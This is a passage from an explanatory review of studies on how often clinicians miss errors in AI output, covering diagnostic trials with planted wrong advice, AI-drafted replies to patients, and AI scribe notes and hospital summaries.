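| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences are larger than the unadjusted ones, which are 11.6 and 14.4 points. Each group had only 22 physicians, so chance differences between the groups can shift the result noticeably, but even the lower end of either interval is a substantial loss.

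A single wrong recommendation probably had an even larger effect. If these averages cover all six cases, and the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those three fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The wrong advice could hardly have misled physicians who didn't read it, so those who did must have lost more than the overall average.

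However, some of that loss comes from the absence of good advice. The comparison group had sound advice from ChatGPT on all six cases, while the other group had it on only three. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a talk abstract, describes the fall as "relative to unassisted physicians", but the trial had no unassisted group. If the sound advice raised scores, physicians working alone would have scored below 84.9%, and the harm compared with having no AI would be smaller than 14 points.

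The physicians also did not record an answer before they saw the advice, so nobody can calculate their RSR, the measure Chanda and colleagues calculated for dermatologists.

### What the trial says about training

Hospitals often propose training as a safeguard, but the trial shows that 20 hours isn't enough. These physicians had practised evaluating a language model's output, were free to ignore ChatGPT, and had an average of more than 12 minutes for each case, yet they still did much worse when its advice contained errors.

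The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. Training could even make matters worse, since someone who has spent hours getting useful answers from ChatGPT may trust it more. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, then give some in each group right advice and others wrong advice.

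Related experiments leave the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 physicians, all of whom had LLM training. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do before using a chatbot on a diagnostic exercise. They didn't reliably distinguish cases where it had helped them from cases where it had misled them. This result is weak evidence about trained physicians, because a lecture is much less training than 20 hours of practice and students have less medical knowledge to check answers with.

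A later trial by Qazi's group suggests that trained physicians can still do better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians again received advice with planted errors in three of six cases, and those who also saw cues about the advice's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

### Diagnosis and management can go wrong separately

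These trials mainly measured the diagnosis or the reasoning behind it. What happens to a patient depends on management, the clinician's decisions about further tests, treatment and follow-up. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites research on second opinions from human experts in which management sometimes changed more often than the diagnosis did. AI advice could have the same effect.

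In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast imaging cases, written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo and checked by two radiologists. The residents read descriptions of the scans but saw no images. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a short statement of what the estimate meant.

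Every case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with a wrong estimate that was 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw only one version of a case. The residents assigned a BI-RADS grade and chose annual screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging or biopsy. The researchers counted a grade as correct if it fell in the right band (1–2, 3 or 4–5).

| | Right AI estimate (150 readings) | Wrong AI estimate (150 readings) | Fall (95% confidence interval) |
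|---|---|---|---|
| Correct BI-RADS band | 109 (72.7%) | 93 (62.0%) | 10.7 points (−0.2 to 21.6) |
| Correct management | 126 (84.0%) | 101 (67.3%) | 16.7 points (6.9 to 26.5) |

Only the fall in management accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.008, compared with p = 0.060 for the grade). A study that recorded only the grades might have found no clear effect from wrong AI estimates. Almost all of the fall in management accuracy came from residents early in their training.

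Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees often judge independently when they grade a lesion but not when they decide what to do. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it appears from the two p-values. Wrong estimates reduced the residents' correct grades by 16 and their correct management decisions by 25, a difference of only nine decisions out of 150. The two confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the data are compatible with an equal effect on grading and management.

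The paper also reports how often residents got only one of the two answers right when the AI was wrong. Among readings with a correct grade, 19.4% had management that followed the wrong estimate. The paper reports a wrong grade with correct management in only 4.3% of evaluations. These percentages don't fit the paper's totals. If 19.4% of the 93 correct grades came with wrong management, that is 18 readings, which leaves 75 where both answers were correct. But the residents chose correct management 101 times, so 26 of those decisions must have come with a wrong grade. That is 17% of the 150 readings, and more than the 18 that had a correct grade and wrong management.

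If that count is right, the 18 readings still matter, because a study that measured only grades would have counted them as successes. It is less certain whether the AI caused them, because these participants also gave no answer before they saw the advice.

### How a diagnosis score can miss the harm

The cancer cases show that counting only correct grades can also understate the harm from wrong advice. With a right estimate, the early-stage residents graded only 11 of 25 cancers correctly but chose correct management for 23. At least 12 times, then, a resident got the grade wrong and still made the right decision, for instance by grading a cancer as 3 and ordering a biopsy anyway. With a wrong estimate, they graded four correctly and managed 12 correctly. Correct grades fell by seven and correct management by 11. Grades had less room to fall because the residents had made so many grading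 errors even with good advice.

The same thing can happen outside radiology. In a hypothetical case, a patient has a blood clot in the lung, but the physician thinks pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis. She puts the chance of a clot at 10% and orders a scan, as she does whenever that chance is above 5%. After receiving AI advice that a clot is very unlikely, she lowers her estimate to 3% and cancels the scan, which would have found the clot. A study that scored only her main diagnosis would find no effect, because that diagnosis was wrong both before and after the advice.

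A physician can also keep the right diagnosis but add a treatment to be safe. If she is confident that a patient has heart failure but the AI strongly suggests pneumonia, she might record heart failure and also prescribe antibiotics. She would get full marks for diagnosis, even though the patient would get a drug he doesn't need.

Scoring only the diagnosis can also exaggerate harm, because a physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis may order a test that soon disproves it, or decide that the patient needs no treatment yet. In the ECG study in *Black Box Warning*, for example, clinicians accepted wrong readings more often than patients received unnecessary drugs.

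The Lahore trial scored next steps together with the diagnosis and supporting evidence, so the total doesn't show which part got worse. Jabbour and colleagues also asked for treatment recommendations, according to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, but their main outcome was diagnostic accuracy.

Some newer experiments directly test how AI advice affects decisions about patient care. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, physicians first said whether a chest X-ray showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They then saw the AI's marking and said whether they would order a CT scan and whether the AI had changed their mind about ordering one. This method relies on physicians to report the AI's influence accurately. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes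 a more realistic test. Physicians examined mannequins standing in for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure for the next hour, with AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. The diagnosis was not in question, so only the prescriptions could show whether unsafe advice had an effect.

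## Errors physicians left in AI-drafted replies to patients

In the experiments with written cases, physicians had to name a diagnosis or choose a treatment, so they had to think about the case whatever the AI suggested. A physician who receives a drafted reply to a patient can send it without thinking about the case.

### How a draft reaches the physician

Patients write to their clinicians through a patient portal, a secure website or app connected to the hospital's electronic records. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 90% of US health systems have one. Message volume rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high, which is the main reason hospitals want help with replies. By 2025, more than 100 health systems were using generative AI in clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and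 cons of AI patient portal messages*.

When a physician opens a message in the record system, she sees the AI's draft next to it. She can send the draft unchanged, edit it, or write her own reply. At NYU, clinicians who want to use the draft press a "Start with Draft" button, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. The draft appears whether or not they press the button, so a physician who writes her own reply may already have read the AI's version.

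### Four errors in 18 drafts

In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages each, with AI-drafted replies to review, edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors, including false statements and potentially harmful omissions. One had a typo in the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not convey the urgency of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

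For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The average physician missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one addressed all four. Just five recognised the problem in the reply about the sick child.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each draft unchanged. Since 13 to 15 left each error in place, between four and eight must have edited the draft without fixing the error. Some may have noticed the problem and corrected it badly, but others probably improved the wording without noticing that the advice was wrong.

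Afterwards the physicians rated the drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* lists the results:

| Statement about the drafts | Physicians who agreed |
|---|---|
| Helpful | 95% |
| Trustworthy | 90% |
| Reduced cognitive workload | 80% |
| Safe to use | 75% |
| Empathetic | 75% |
| Accurate | 70% |

Fifteen physicians considered the drafts safe, and at least 14 of them had just sent a patient a reply containing an error. Their ratings are more reasonable than that suggests, because 14 of the 18 drafts were free of the errors the researchers were studying. A physician who had noticed one mistake could still fairly call the drafts helpful. But the ratings show that a hospital can't use physicians' opinions of the drafts' safety to find out whether they are catching errors.

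In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani suggest several reasons why the physicians left errors in the drafts. They may have relied too much on the tool, been less critical of drafts that matched their expectations, or found it hard to think of another diagnosis once the draft had supplied one. They may also have become less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. All are plausible, but the simulation wasn't designed to tell them apart.

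### What 20 physicians and four errors can show

The sample was small, so the miss rate of 13 in 20 has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 43% to 82%. Even at the low end, physicians like these would miss such an error about four times in ten. The interval is too wide to rank the four errors, since a difference between 13 and 15 misses could easily be chance.

The small number of errors is a bigger limitation. Twenty physicians and four errors give 80 chances to catch a mistake, but adding physicians would only make the estimate for those four drafts more precise. A reply that greeted the patient by the wrong name would probably have had a much lower miss rate. The average also gives a typo the same weight as a missed emergency. If the medication was still recognisable despite the typo, a physician who let it through did far less harm than one who told a parent that a child with ketoacidosis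 had a stomach bug.

Biro and colleagues also had no group of physicians writing replies from scratch, so the miss rate measures how well physicians checked the drafts, not how much harm the drafts did. Some physicians might have overlooked ketoacidosis or given the same outdated vaccination advice even without a draft. In other cases, the draft may have stopped a physician from asking a question she would otherwise have asked.

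### A comparison with replies written from scratch

A small Indian experiment, *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), did include unaided replies. Nine eye surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change in its draft. Other surgeons then rated the answers without being told how they had been produced.

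The surgeons gave 14 harmful ratings to answers written from scratch, seven to edited drafts and five to drafts revised by instruction. Answers that began as AI drafts also scored higher for accuracy and completeness, even though the surgeons who could edit the drafts directly changed only 34 of 144. Some said they left in advice they disagreed with. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but kept the draft's one week because it was "not completely wrong".

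If the drafts are good enough, physicians who check them loosely can still send safer replies than they would have written themselves. As with the hypothetical clinician who read 100 cases, overall results can improve even when clinicians miss the AI's errors.

This doesn't invalidate the result from Baltimore and Washington. The surgeons there answered routine questions that many patients ask, and nobody had planted errors in the drafts to test them. The raters may also have favoured longer answers. Answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters and edited drafts averaged 335, so raters could often tell from the length how the surgeon had produced an answer. A surgeon in a clinic can keep an answer short because she knows the patient, but a rater may judge the same answer dangerously incomplete.

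### GPT-4's replies to cancer patients

An earlier study by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tried to measure how often drafts were dangerous before physicians edited them. It was published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024. According to the hospital group, the researchers used GPT-4 to create 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question. Six radiation oncologists first wrote their own replies, then later reviewed and edited replies written by GPT-4.

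The oncologists considered 82.1% of GPT-4's drafts safe and 58.3% acceptable to send without editing. They thought that, if sent unedited, 7.1% could put the patient at risk and 0.6% could risk the patient's death. Most of the dangerous drafts failed to tell the patient to seek care urgently. Two of the four errors in Biro and colleagues' simulation were of this kind, which suggests that the simulation's drafts were realistic in at least that respect.

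The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the oncologists had written unaided, and often kept GPT-4's educational material. Mass General Brigham's researchers took this as a sign that the oncologists valued the material, but also warned about over-reliance. Both may be right. Similarity to a draft is a problem only where the draft is wrong, and the published figures don't include how many of the dangerous drafts were still dangerous after editing.

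The oncologists also didn't know whether a person or a machine had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases they guessed a person. So trust in AI can't fully explain why they tended to keep the text. Anchoring seems a better explanation, and a colleague's draft might have had the same effect.

The 7.1% figure is for GPT-4 and shouldn't be applied to current models. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages. Drafts from the tool built into Epic, a widely used record system, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from the hospital's own GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro set-ups averaged 4.27 and 4.39. Those two models are no longer new either. The study did not establish that the better drafts were clinically safe. Better drafts may also make physicians less watchful, so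 the share of errors they miss could rise as the number of errors falls.

### What clinicians do with drafts in practice

In real clinics, most AI-drafted replies go unused. In the live studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 12% of drafts in one, 20% in another and 17.5% in a third, where use rose to 35.8% after nurses joined. In the third study, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. In an NYU study of more than 55,000 messages, use rose from 12% in October 2023 to about 20% by August 2024. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 366 studies, 35 of them on AI-drafted replies. In the live trials among those 35, clinicians also used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

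The evidence is mixed on whether drafts save clinicians time. In one of the live studies, the time clinicians spent reading messages and writing replies did not change, although they reported feeling less burdened. In another, they spent longer reading and no less time replying. At NYU, replies that started from a draft took about 7% less time, but clinicians chose when to use a draft and may have done so for easier messages. The NYU researchers also estimated that reading the draft as well as the patient's message more than doubles reading time.

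In the cataract experiment, surgeons took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds to handle an AI draft. When they edited the draft, they took 50 seconds, which suggests that nearly all the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged. That is fine if the draft is right, but a clinic may not get both quick replies and careful corrections from the same drafts.

### The Dartmouth analysis

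In July 2026, Dartmouth researchers presented an analysis of a portal that uses AI to draft replies to patients. The university's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, warns that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply. It says the team analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and calls the work the first large-scale study of such a portal.

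*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) used 146,000 conversations made up of patients' messages and the replies that clinicians wrote between 2020 and 2024. The researchers trained models on about 144,000 of them and drew their much smaller test sets from the rest. The hospital didn't allow the models to answer live messages, and no clinician in the study edited a draft for a patient, so the study doesn't measure how often physicians leave errors in AI-drafted replies.

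Instead, the researchers estimated the editing with another language model. It compared an AI draft with a clinician's reply to the same message, sentence by sentence. Anything in the clinician's reply but not in the draft counted as something the clinician would have to add, and anything only in the draft as something she would have to delete. They combined two measures:

Precision = share of the draft that the clinician could keep

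Recall = share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained

Edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Edit-F1 measures how much content a draft shares with the clinician's reply, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as cutting the clinician's editing by about a quarter. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 0.24. Clinicians answer the same message so differently that a low score mostly reflects their preferences, and a sound draft can still score badly.

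In the analysis, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special prompting or training did so in 2%, a difference that matters for safety. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, and clinicians did so in 34%. In an example from Dartmouth's announcement, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI suggested adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

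Seegmiller and colleagues' method would count that question as an edit the physician needs to make. But the physician thought of it while writing her own reply. The method can't measure whether she would still have thought of it after reading a fluent paragraph about diet, and Biro and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that she would.

### Why rejected and edited drafts don't show that errors are caught

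Clinicians reject drafts for many reasons, including length, an unsuitable tone and irrelevant content. Low rates of use therefore do not show that they check drafts carefully, even if they reject four in five and rewrite most of the others.

Two clinics could both report using 20% of drafts but send different numbers of dangerous replies. Suppose each receives 1,000 drafts, 70 of them dangerous, and uses 200. Clinicians at the first clinic spot and discard all 70. Those at the second discard drafts only because they dislike the tone, so about 14 of the 200 they use are dangerous. If they then miss two-thirds of those, as in the simulation, about nine patients receive dangerous advice.

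Heavy editing is also weak evidence that physicians are catching errors. In the Mass General Brigham study, the oncologists considered far more drafts safe than ready to send, so many of the changes they wanted were unrelated to safety. Sharma and colleagues sorted the surgeons' edits and counted 63 deletions of unnecessary detail, 43 additions, nine changes of wording and only 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content.

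Researchers often measure editing by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final reply. Correcting a misspelt medication might change one letter, while removing a paragraph of pleasantries changes hundreds. A physician who cuts the pleasantries but misses the misspelling will therefore seem to have edited more carefully than one who only corrects the medication.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for errors in 1,570 drafts at Stanford Health Care, of which clinicians had used 132. The model flagged an average of 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded. Clinicians seem to avoid the worst drafts, particularly ones with conspicuous faults such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer.

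Chen and colleagues also report that some subtler clinical errors, such as failing to send a patient for more urgent care, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the drafts that clinicians used. This would fit with clinicians judging drafts mainly by their obvious faults, but the evidence is weak. The model flagged only 36 errors in the used drafts, so differences of about one percentage point amount to one or two errors at most. The model's error identification was also unreliable. When a physician reviewed 100 of the messages, the errors the physician found matched the model's exactly in only half.

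Even a perfect count of errors in the drafts clinicians used wouldn't show how many reached patients, because clinicians could have corrected them before sending. Researchers would have to identify the errors in a sample of real drafts and check whether each one remained in the reply the clinician sent. Chen and colleagues checked only the drafts, but Stanford's records would allow this comparison because they include 146,681 sets of a patient's message, the AI's draft and the final reply.

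## Errors clinicians left in AI-drafted notes and summaries

An error in a signed clinical note can spread. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that another clinician may copy it into a later note, a referral may repeat it, and other software may use it as data. When an AI scribe or another language model drafts the note, the clinician who signs it is often the last person to check it before that happens. Researchers have measured three different things about this step:

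Draft error rate = drafts with at least one error ÷ all drafts

Editing rate = words the clinician changed ÷ words in the final note

Survival rate = draft errors still in the signed note ÷ all errors in the drafts

Only the survival rate, the share of the software's own errors that clinicians left in, shows whether clinicians catch errors. It corresponds to the miss rate in the experiments with planted errors. The draft error rate measures how often the software makes mistakes, and a high editing rate is weak evidence that clinicians corrected them, as with replies to patients. Most published figures are draft error rates or editing rates.

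### How many scribe drafts contain errors

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. None of the consultations involved a real patient. Some were recordings of clinicians with actors, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves.

An AI model searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to check. Two AI reviewers compared each of these with the transcript and rejected it if they could justify doing so. One reviewer was the same model that had run the searches, and a third model settled disagreements. This process confirmed 618 of the possible errors, in 177 notes (31.3% of all notes). Several searches could find the same error, so the 618 represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

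Some of these errors would be hard to spot without remembering the conversation. One clinician recommended up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, an error that could lead a hospital to withhold a drug the patient urgently needed. Other errors should have been obvious to the clinician. For example, two of the scribes described physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls.

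The scribes had no access to a patient record. In a hospital, a record might have supplied the names and dates that they invented. Excluding invented names and dates, the share of notes with a confirmed error falls to 24.8%.

### How the reviewing standard changes the count

Fox and colleagues also tested how far the result depended on their method. They had the stricter of the two AI reviewers judge 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes again, under a more lenient instruction. This time the model had to keep any error a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, rather than reject whatever it could.

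| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Milder model, told to reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes can therefore have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on what the reviewer counts. Fox and colleagues don't treat either figure as the true rate. The lenient instruction is closer to what a hospital expects of a clinician who signs a note, but reviewers who follow it also count small faults that would never affect a patient.

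A physician who co-wrote the paper and an independent clinician reviewed 46 possible errors between them and accepted 45 as genuine, including all 13 that the AI reviewers had rejected. The strict count may therefore be too low, but Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians asked to check flagged errors may tend to accept them.

Error rates in AI drafts also need to be compared with those in notes that clinicians write themselves. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to check 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The 31.3% came from a different check, so the two results don't show that AI scribes are more accurate than clinicians. According to the audit by Fox and colleagues, a scribe vendor applied the same test to both kinds of note and reported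 invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

### What physicians at UC Davis found and changed

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, measured errors in AI-drafted notes and physicians' editing of them in working clinics. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts, all from their own visits and usually on the same day. For each type of error they found, they scored the harm it could do if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

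Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error with a score of 4 or 5. One wrongly said the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. Omissions were the most common problem and occurred in 18% of drafts.

If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error this serious. The real number could be higher, because the physicians could only report errors they noticed. A physician who overlooked a wrong dose while filling in the survey would probably have overlooked it when signing the note too, so the survey is least reliable for errors that stayed in signed notes.

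About 32% of the drafts had at least one error that the physician considered more than negligible. The similarity to the 31.3% in the audit of three scribes is probably a coincidence, because the UC Davis physicians relied on memory and their own sense of what belonged in the note, while the audit's AI reviewers had a transcript and an instruction to reject.

The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

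It's unclear from these figures whether physicians checked the drafts very well or very poorly. Two-thirds of the rated drafts had no error above the negligible level, so physicians could have left 15% of notes untouched without missing anything important. But those notes could also have included many of the serious errors.

Taylor and colleagues don't report whether physicians edited the drafts that had errors. They look at whether the vendor's editing figures correlate with physicians' ratings.

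### An invented splint

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) followed one error from AI drafts into the final notes at a Seoul hospital. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases.

The researchers checked the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed the invented treatment from the note, but the least experienced left it in.

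That is a miss rate of one in six, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, and the rate covers only this one mistake. The mistake was also easier to catch than it would be in many hospitals, because every physician had written up the same patient earlier in the session and could compare the draft with their own version.

For the six omissions, Song and colleagues checked the notes the physicians had written by hand, without AI. In 21 of 36 cases, the physician had left out the same item, which the researchers take as a sign that the missing details were minor. But the paper doesn't report how often physicians restored the missing items when they edited the AI drafts, so the rate at which errors remained after editing is known for only one of the seven.

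Three other emergency physicians, who didn't know how each note had been produced, scored the notes from 1 to 5. The edited notes scored higher for correctness than the handwritten ones (4.38 compared with 4.20), but slightly lower than the drafts before editing (4.45). This is weak evidence that editing made the drafts less correct, because the raters agreed poorly on correctness and saw each unedited draft six times. When the researchers used only the first rating of each case, the difference was no longer significant. Editing made the notes more concise, and the physicians who edited them probably spent some of their effort on shortening the text.

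### Hospital summaries after three minutes of editing

A larger experiment at NYU Langone Health in New York, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), compared two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays. A physician had written one for the patient's real record, and a tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had drafted the other. Ten residents read each patient's record for 10 minutes and then had three minutes to improve each summary. Nobody told them whether a physician or the AI tool had written it.

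Senior physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs, also without knowing their origin. They made 200 comparisons of how free the summaries were from invented or wrong statements:

| Judgement | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Edited physician summary better | 52 (26.0%) |
| No difference | 129 (64.5%) |
| Edited AI summary better | 19 (9.5%) |

The difference was slight in 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the physician summary. The senior physicians attributed many of the AI errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. They also rated the edited AI summaries as more complete, and overall quality did not differ significantly.

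Small and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they make now. The comparison supports only the conclusion that more invented content remained in the AI summaries after editing. Nobody counted the errors before editing, so the residents may have been equally good at checking both kinds of summary. For example, if an AI draft had four wrong statements and a physician's summary had two, residents who corrected half of the errors in each would leave two in the AI draft and one in the physician's summary.

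Trust in AI is also an incomplete explanation, since the residents didn't know which summaries came from AI, although they may have guessed. The tool is now old. It worked from summaries of earlier summaries because the models could not read a whole record at once, and the researchers say this often put events in the wrong order.

A low editing rate does not prove that a draft is good. In the same experiment, residents changed 31.5% of the AI summaries and 44.8% of the physicians' summaries, but the AI summaries still ended up with more invented content. Small and colleagues interpret the lower editing rate as a sign that the AI summaries were better. Most of the gap came from additions, which averaged 197 characters for an AI summary and 359 for a physician's. Average deletions were similar (396 and 422 characters). The AI summaries needed less editing largely because they left out less.

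### Two checks on speech-recognition drafts

Before AI scribes, hospitals faced a similar problem with notes that physicians dictated to speech-recognition software. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This result still serves as evidence that human review works.

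Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, collected 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016. A professional transcriptionist corrected each speech recognition draft before the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with the audio recording, and two physicians decided which errors could affect the patient's care or cause other problems, such as a billing error.

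| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed 427 of the 447 errors that disappeared between the first draft and the signed note. They left 41 errors, which the physicians reduced to 21. If the physicians added no errors of their own, they missed about half of the 41.

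The transcriptionists had probably removed the easiest errors to spot, so physicians might catch a larger share in a raw draft. They would also have more than 11 times as many errors to find. An AI scribe's draft usually goes straight to the clinician, so the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is a poor guide to what the clinician's review would achieve.

Some of the physicians probably didn't read their notes at all. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with a row of question marks for the physician to replace. These are much easier to notice than a plausible wrong dose, yet 16 of the signed notes still contained them, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant.

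Speech-recognition errors can also be easier to spot than a language model's. The software may write "grown mass" for "groin mass", and an attentive reader may notice the odd phrase. An AI scribe that invents an examination describes it in normal medical prose, so the wording doesn't reveal the error.

### When doctors are told to look for errors

A physician who edits a note is also trying to finish it, make it readable and move on to the next patient. For *MEDEC*, a test set for software that detects medical errors, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) asked two doctors only to look for mistakes.

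About half of the texts in the test contained one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, and the rest had none. Most of the texts came from medical exam questions. The others were real hospital notes, where medical students planted errors by replacing a correct term with a wrong one that contradicted at least two other parts of the note. The doctors reviewed 569 texts, said whether each contained an error, and tried to find and correct the sentence with the error.

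| Texts | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Based on exam questions | 81% | 69% |
| Real hospital notes | 76% | 77% |
| All | 80% | 72% |

These percentages show how often each doctor was right about whether a text contained an error. Someone who guessed would be right about half the time. Among the texts with errors, the doctors failed to flag between 17% and 31% of those in diagnosis, management, treatment and drug choice. (They also missed some errors about which organism had caused an infection, but the test had very few of those.)

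Even these figures overstate how many errors the doctors would have corrected. The first doctor correctly judged whether a hospital note contained an error 76% of the time, but this fell to 42% when the answer also had to identify the right sentence. In about a third of the notes, the doctor correctly said that something was wrong but pointed to the wrong sentence. Because these were real notes, the doctor may have found some other questionable statement, but the planted error would have stayed in.

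The doctors in this test missed a smaller share of errors than the physicians who edited replies in Biro and colleagues' simulation, who missed about two-thirds on average. It probably helped that the doctors were told to look for errors and knew that errors were common. But the two experiments used different texts and errors, so the size of the benefit is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same drafts to two randomly chosen groups, asking one to prepare them for signing and the other to find the mistakes.

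The doctors in the test also had less information than a clinician who signs an AI scribe's note. They could find errors only by using medical knowledge or noticing contradictions in the text. If a note lists a reasonable but incorrect dose of a common drug, a doctor who never saw the patient can't tell, but the clinician who prescribed it might remember the correct dose.

### The comparison that is still missing

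None of these studies followed errors in AI-scribe notes from the consultation to the signed version. Fox and colleagues had transcripts and drafts, but no clinicians signed the drafts. Taylor and colleagues had clinicians, ratings and editing figures, but did not check whether the errors that physicians reported remained in the signed notes. Sorin and Klang call for research that follows errors from the consultation to the signed note, and then into the later notes, referrals and orders that reuse the text.

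A direct study would trace errors from the draft to the final version, as researchers could do with Stanford's replies to patients, but it would also need a recording or transcript of each real consultation. Reviewers would have to look for errors the clinician introduced while editing, too.

The results of such a study would depend less on what reviewers count as an error than a count of draft errors does. If reviewers apply the same definition to the draft and the final version, a narrower definition lowers both counts, but the share of errors left uncorrected may change much less. That share could still change if clinicians correct serious errors more often than trivial ones, so the researchers would have to report serious and trivial errors separately.

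The study would also need notes that the same clinicians wrote without AI, because loosely checked drafts may still be safer than what clinicians write themselves, as with the replies about cataract surgery.

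## Whether experience protects against wrong AI advice

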